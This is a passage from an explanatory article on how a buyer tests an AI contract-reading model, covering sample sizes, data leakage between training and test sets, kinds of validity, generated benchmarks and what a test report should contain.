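Meanwhile, the firm could use the model for clean files and have lawyers read the other 40% of contracts. If the lawyers get 99% of those right, overall accuracy would be 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 99% = 96.6%. The margin is about 2.6 points, so the true overall figure could be as low as 94.0%. If the model stayed at 95% on clean files, about 260 labelled clean contracts would raise the lower end of the overall estimate to 95%, so she needs 160 more.

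The size of a real test should therefore depend on the decision. Halving the margin on the overall estimate would take about 800 contracts of all three kinds, but this plan requires only more clean ones. The buyer should fix the number in advance. If she keeps adding contracts and stops as soon as the result looks good enough, she is more likely to accept a model that scored well by luck.

### Once real contracts enter the training data

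The supplier may offer to improve the model by training it on the firm's contracts. Suppose the supplier trains it on 100 of the 200 labelled contracts, and the new version gets 96 of the other 100 right. The real test is now an in-distribution test, because the training and test sets may both contain contracts from the same law firms, on the same forms and from the same scanner.

What to hold back depends on how the firm will use the model:

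- If contracts will arrive from new companies or law firms, every contract from some of the existing ones should stay out of training.
- If the same companies will keep sending contracts, the supplier can train on those received up to June and test on those received from July.
- If the supplier wants to sell the model to other firms, he should hold back whole clients.

Holding back one client tests the model on only one new client. A supplier with ten clients can train ten versions, leaving a different client out of each, and test each version on the client left out. The spread of the ten scores gives some idea of how the model might score on an eleventh. Testing on documents from a later period can have a similar weakness, because a few months may include an unusual batch of contracts or none of the forms that a new customer will send next year.

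The supplier should split the contracts by source before sorting them into clean files and scans. Otherwise, the digital original of an agreement could go into training and the scan of its signed copy into the test. Qiu made a similar mistake at first. GSM-Symbolic has easier and harder templates based on the same original questions, and Qiu split the templates separately within each level of difficulty. No template appeared on both sides of the split, but 28 to 37 original questions did. Splitting by original question barely changed the main prediction but changed the results for a less stable measure.

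The supplier should use a separate validation set to choose between versions, and use the held-back contracts only for one final test. Otherwise, after twenty attempts, part of the winning version's lead may be due to luck with those contracts.

### Matching the claim to the evidence

"The model finds renewal dates with 97% accuracy" leaves out whose contracts the figure covers, and the test required depends on that. A claim about the buyer's incoming contracts requires a random sample of them. A claim about new clients requires contracts from several held-back clients. A claim that the model is better than a rival requires both models' results on the same contracts.

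Measurement researchers call this a question of validity, meaning whether the evidence supports how people interpret a score. Salaudeen and colleagues (2025) developed a framework that starts with the claim and then identifies the evidence it needs. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) adopts this framework. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) defines three kinds of evidence that apply here.

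Content validity is whether a test covers the whole task or only the part that is easy to measure. The supplier's test fails on this point if it includes no amendments. Criterion validity is whether the score agrees with an accepted outside standard. The buyer can check this because lawyers can determine most renewal dates. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* had to leave out criterion validity because its subjects have no accepted standard. Construct validity is whether scores relate to other measures as expected. For example, a test of reading contracts should agree more with other tests of that skill than with tests of arithmetic.

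Agreement between two benchmarks can mislead if both are faulty. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) therefore examines 56 benchmarks in groups, comparing those meant to measure similar things with those that are not. According to *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), a 2025 review by Bean and colleagues found that slightly less than half of the benchmarks it examined reported no justification or evidence that they measured what they were supposed to. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports that the same review found 27% relied at least partly on convenience samples, meaning items that were easy to obtain.

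Truong, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Generating Valid Context-Specific Benchmarks through Expert Guidance*, apply these ideas to generated tests. They ask experts to describe who will use a system, what it should do, what every test item must contain and what should vary. A language model then writes the items from that description. They evaluate the items on four criteria:

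- Coverage is the share of the relevant combinations of factors that appear in enough items.
- Diversity measures how much the items differ in content.
- Content realism measures whether real users would bring such a situation to the system.
- Stylistic realism measures whether the items read like what those users write.

Coverage here refers to combinations of features, however common each combination is, not to the share of the buyer's documents that a generator can produce. A contract test with five kinds of renewal clause, three amendment histories and four ways of capturing a page would have 60 combinations to cover.

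Truong and colleagues tried the method with social workers who use chatbots to prepare for meetings with teachers. Five of six preferred its items to those from a simpler method that gave the language model a short description and a few examples. Coverage rose from 0.16 to 0.23, so even the better test missed most combinations. Adding real examples to the experts' description reduced coverage by about 3% on average, perhaps because the language model imitated those examples too closely.

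The experts also noticed things that the automatic measures missed. They rated the new method's writing style as more realistic, an improvement the automatic measure did not show. They distinguished between situations that happen and situations for which they would consult a chatbot. The contract buyer needs to make the same distinction, because a firm may hold thousands of expired agreements whose renewal dates nobody will look up.

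The experiment involved 100 items per method and one small organisation. Its four criteria describe the test items, which Truong and colleagues distinguish from evidence that appears only when models or people use the items. A supplier's generated test could score well on all four criteria and still overstate accuracy on real contracts.

### What to report

*EvalSafetyGap* recommends stating the intended interpretation of a score, the population, the way the test was run and the decision it will inform. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) collected 730 recommendations from 52 studies and organised them into five parts, from the design of a test to its publication. For a document model with both generated and real scores, a useful report would include:

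- the claim, including which documents and what period it covers
- the generator's version, its templates and sources, and the rule that produces its answers
- the overlap between the training data and each test, and how the supplier looked for it
- where the real documents came from, who chose them, what they left out and whether any entered training
- the unit of sampling, such as a page, a contract or a client, and how many of each the test contains
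- the number of documents and the score in each group, the weights, and intervals for the groups and the total
- who labelled the real documents and how often they disagreed
- for any automatic checker, its version, instructions, correlation with the human labels and effective number of labels

The buyer could then write a short summary: "On contracts like those the firm received this year, the model found the right renewal date in 89.5% of cases (95% interval 85.5% to 93.5%). It scored 95% on clean files, 85% on scans and 70% on unfamiliar formats. It scored 97% on the supplier's generated contracts."

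*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that test makers should also release the result for each item. The buyer cannot publish her contracts, but she could share a table with one row per contract, showing the contract's group, a code for the company that sent it, and whether the model was right. Another firm could then reweight her results to match its own mix of documents, and a statistician could check whether most of the errors came from a few companies.
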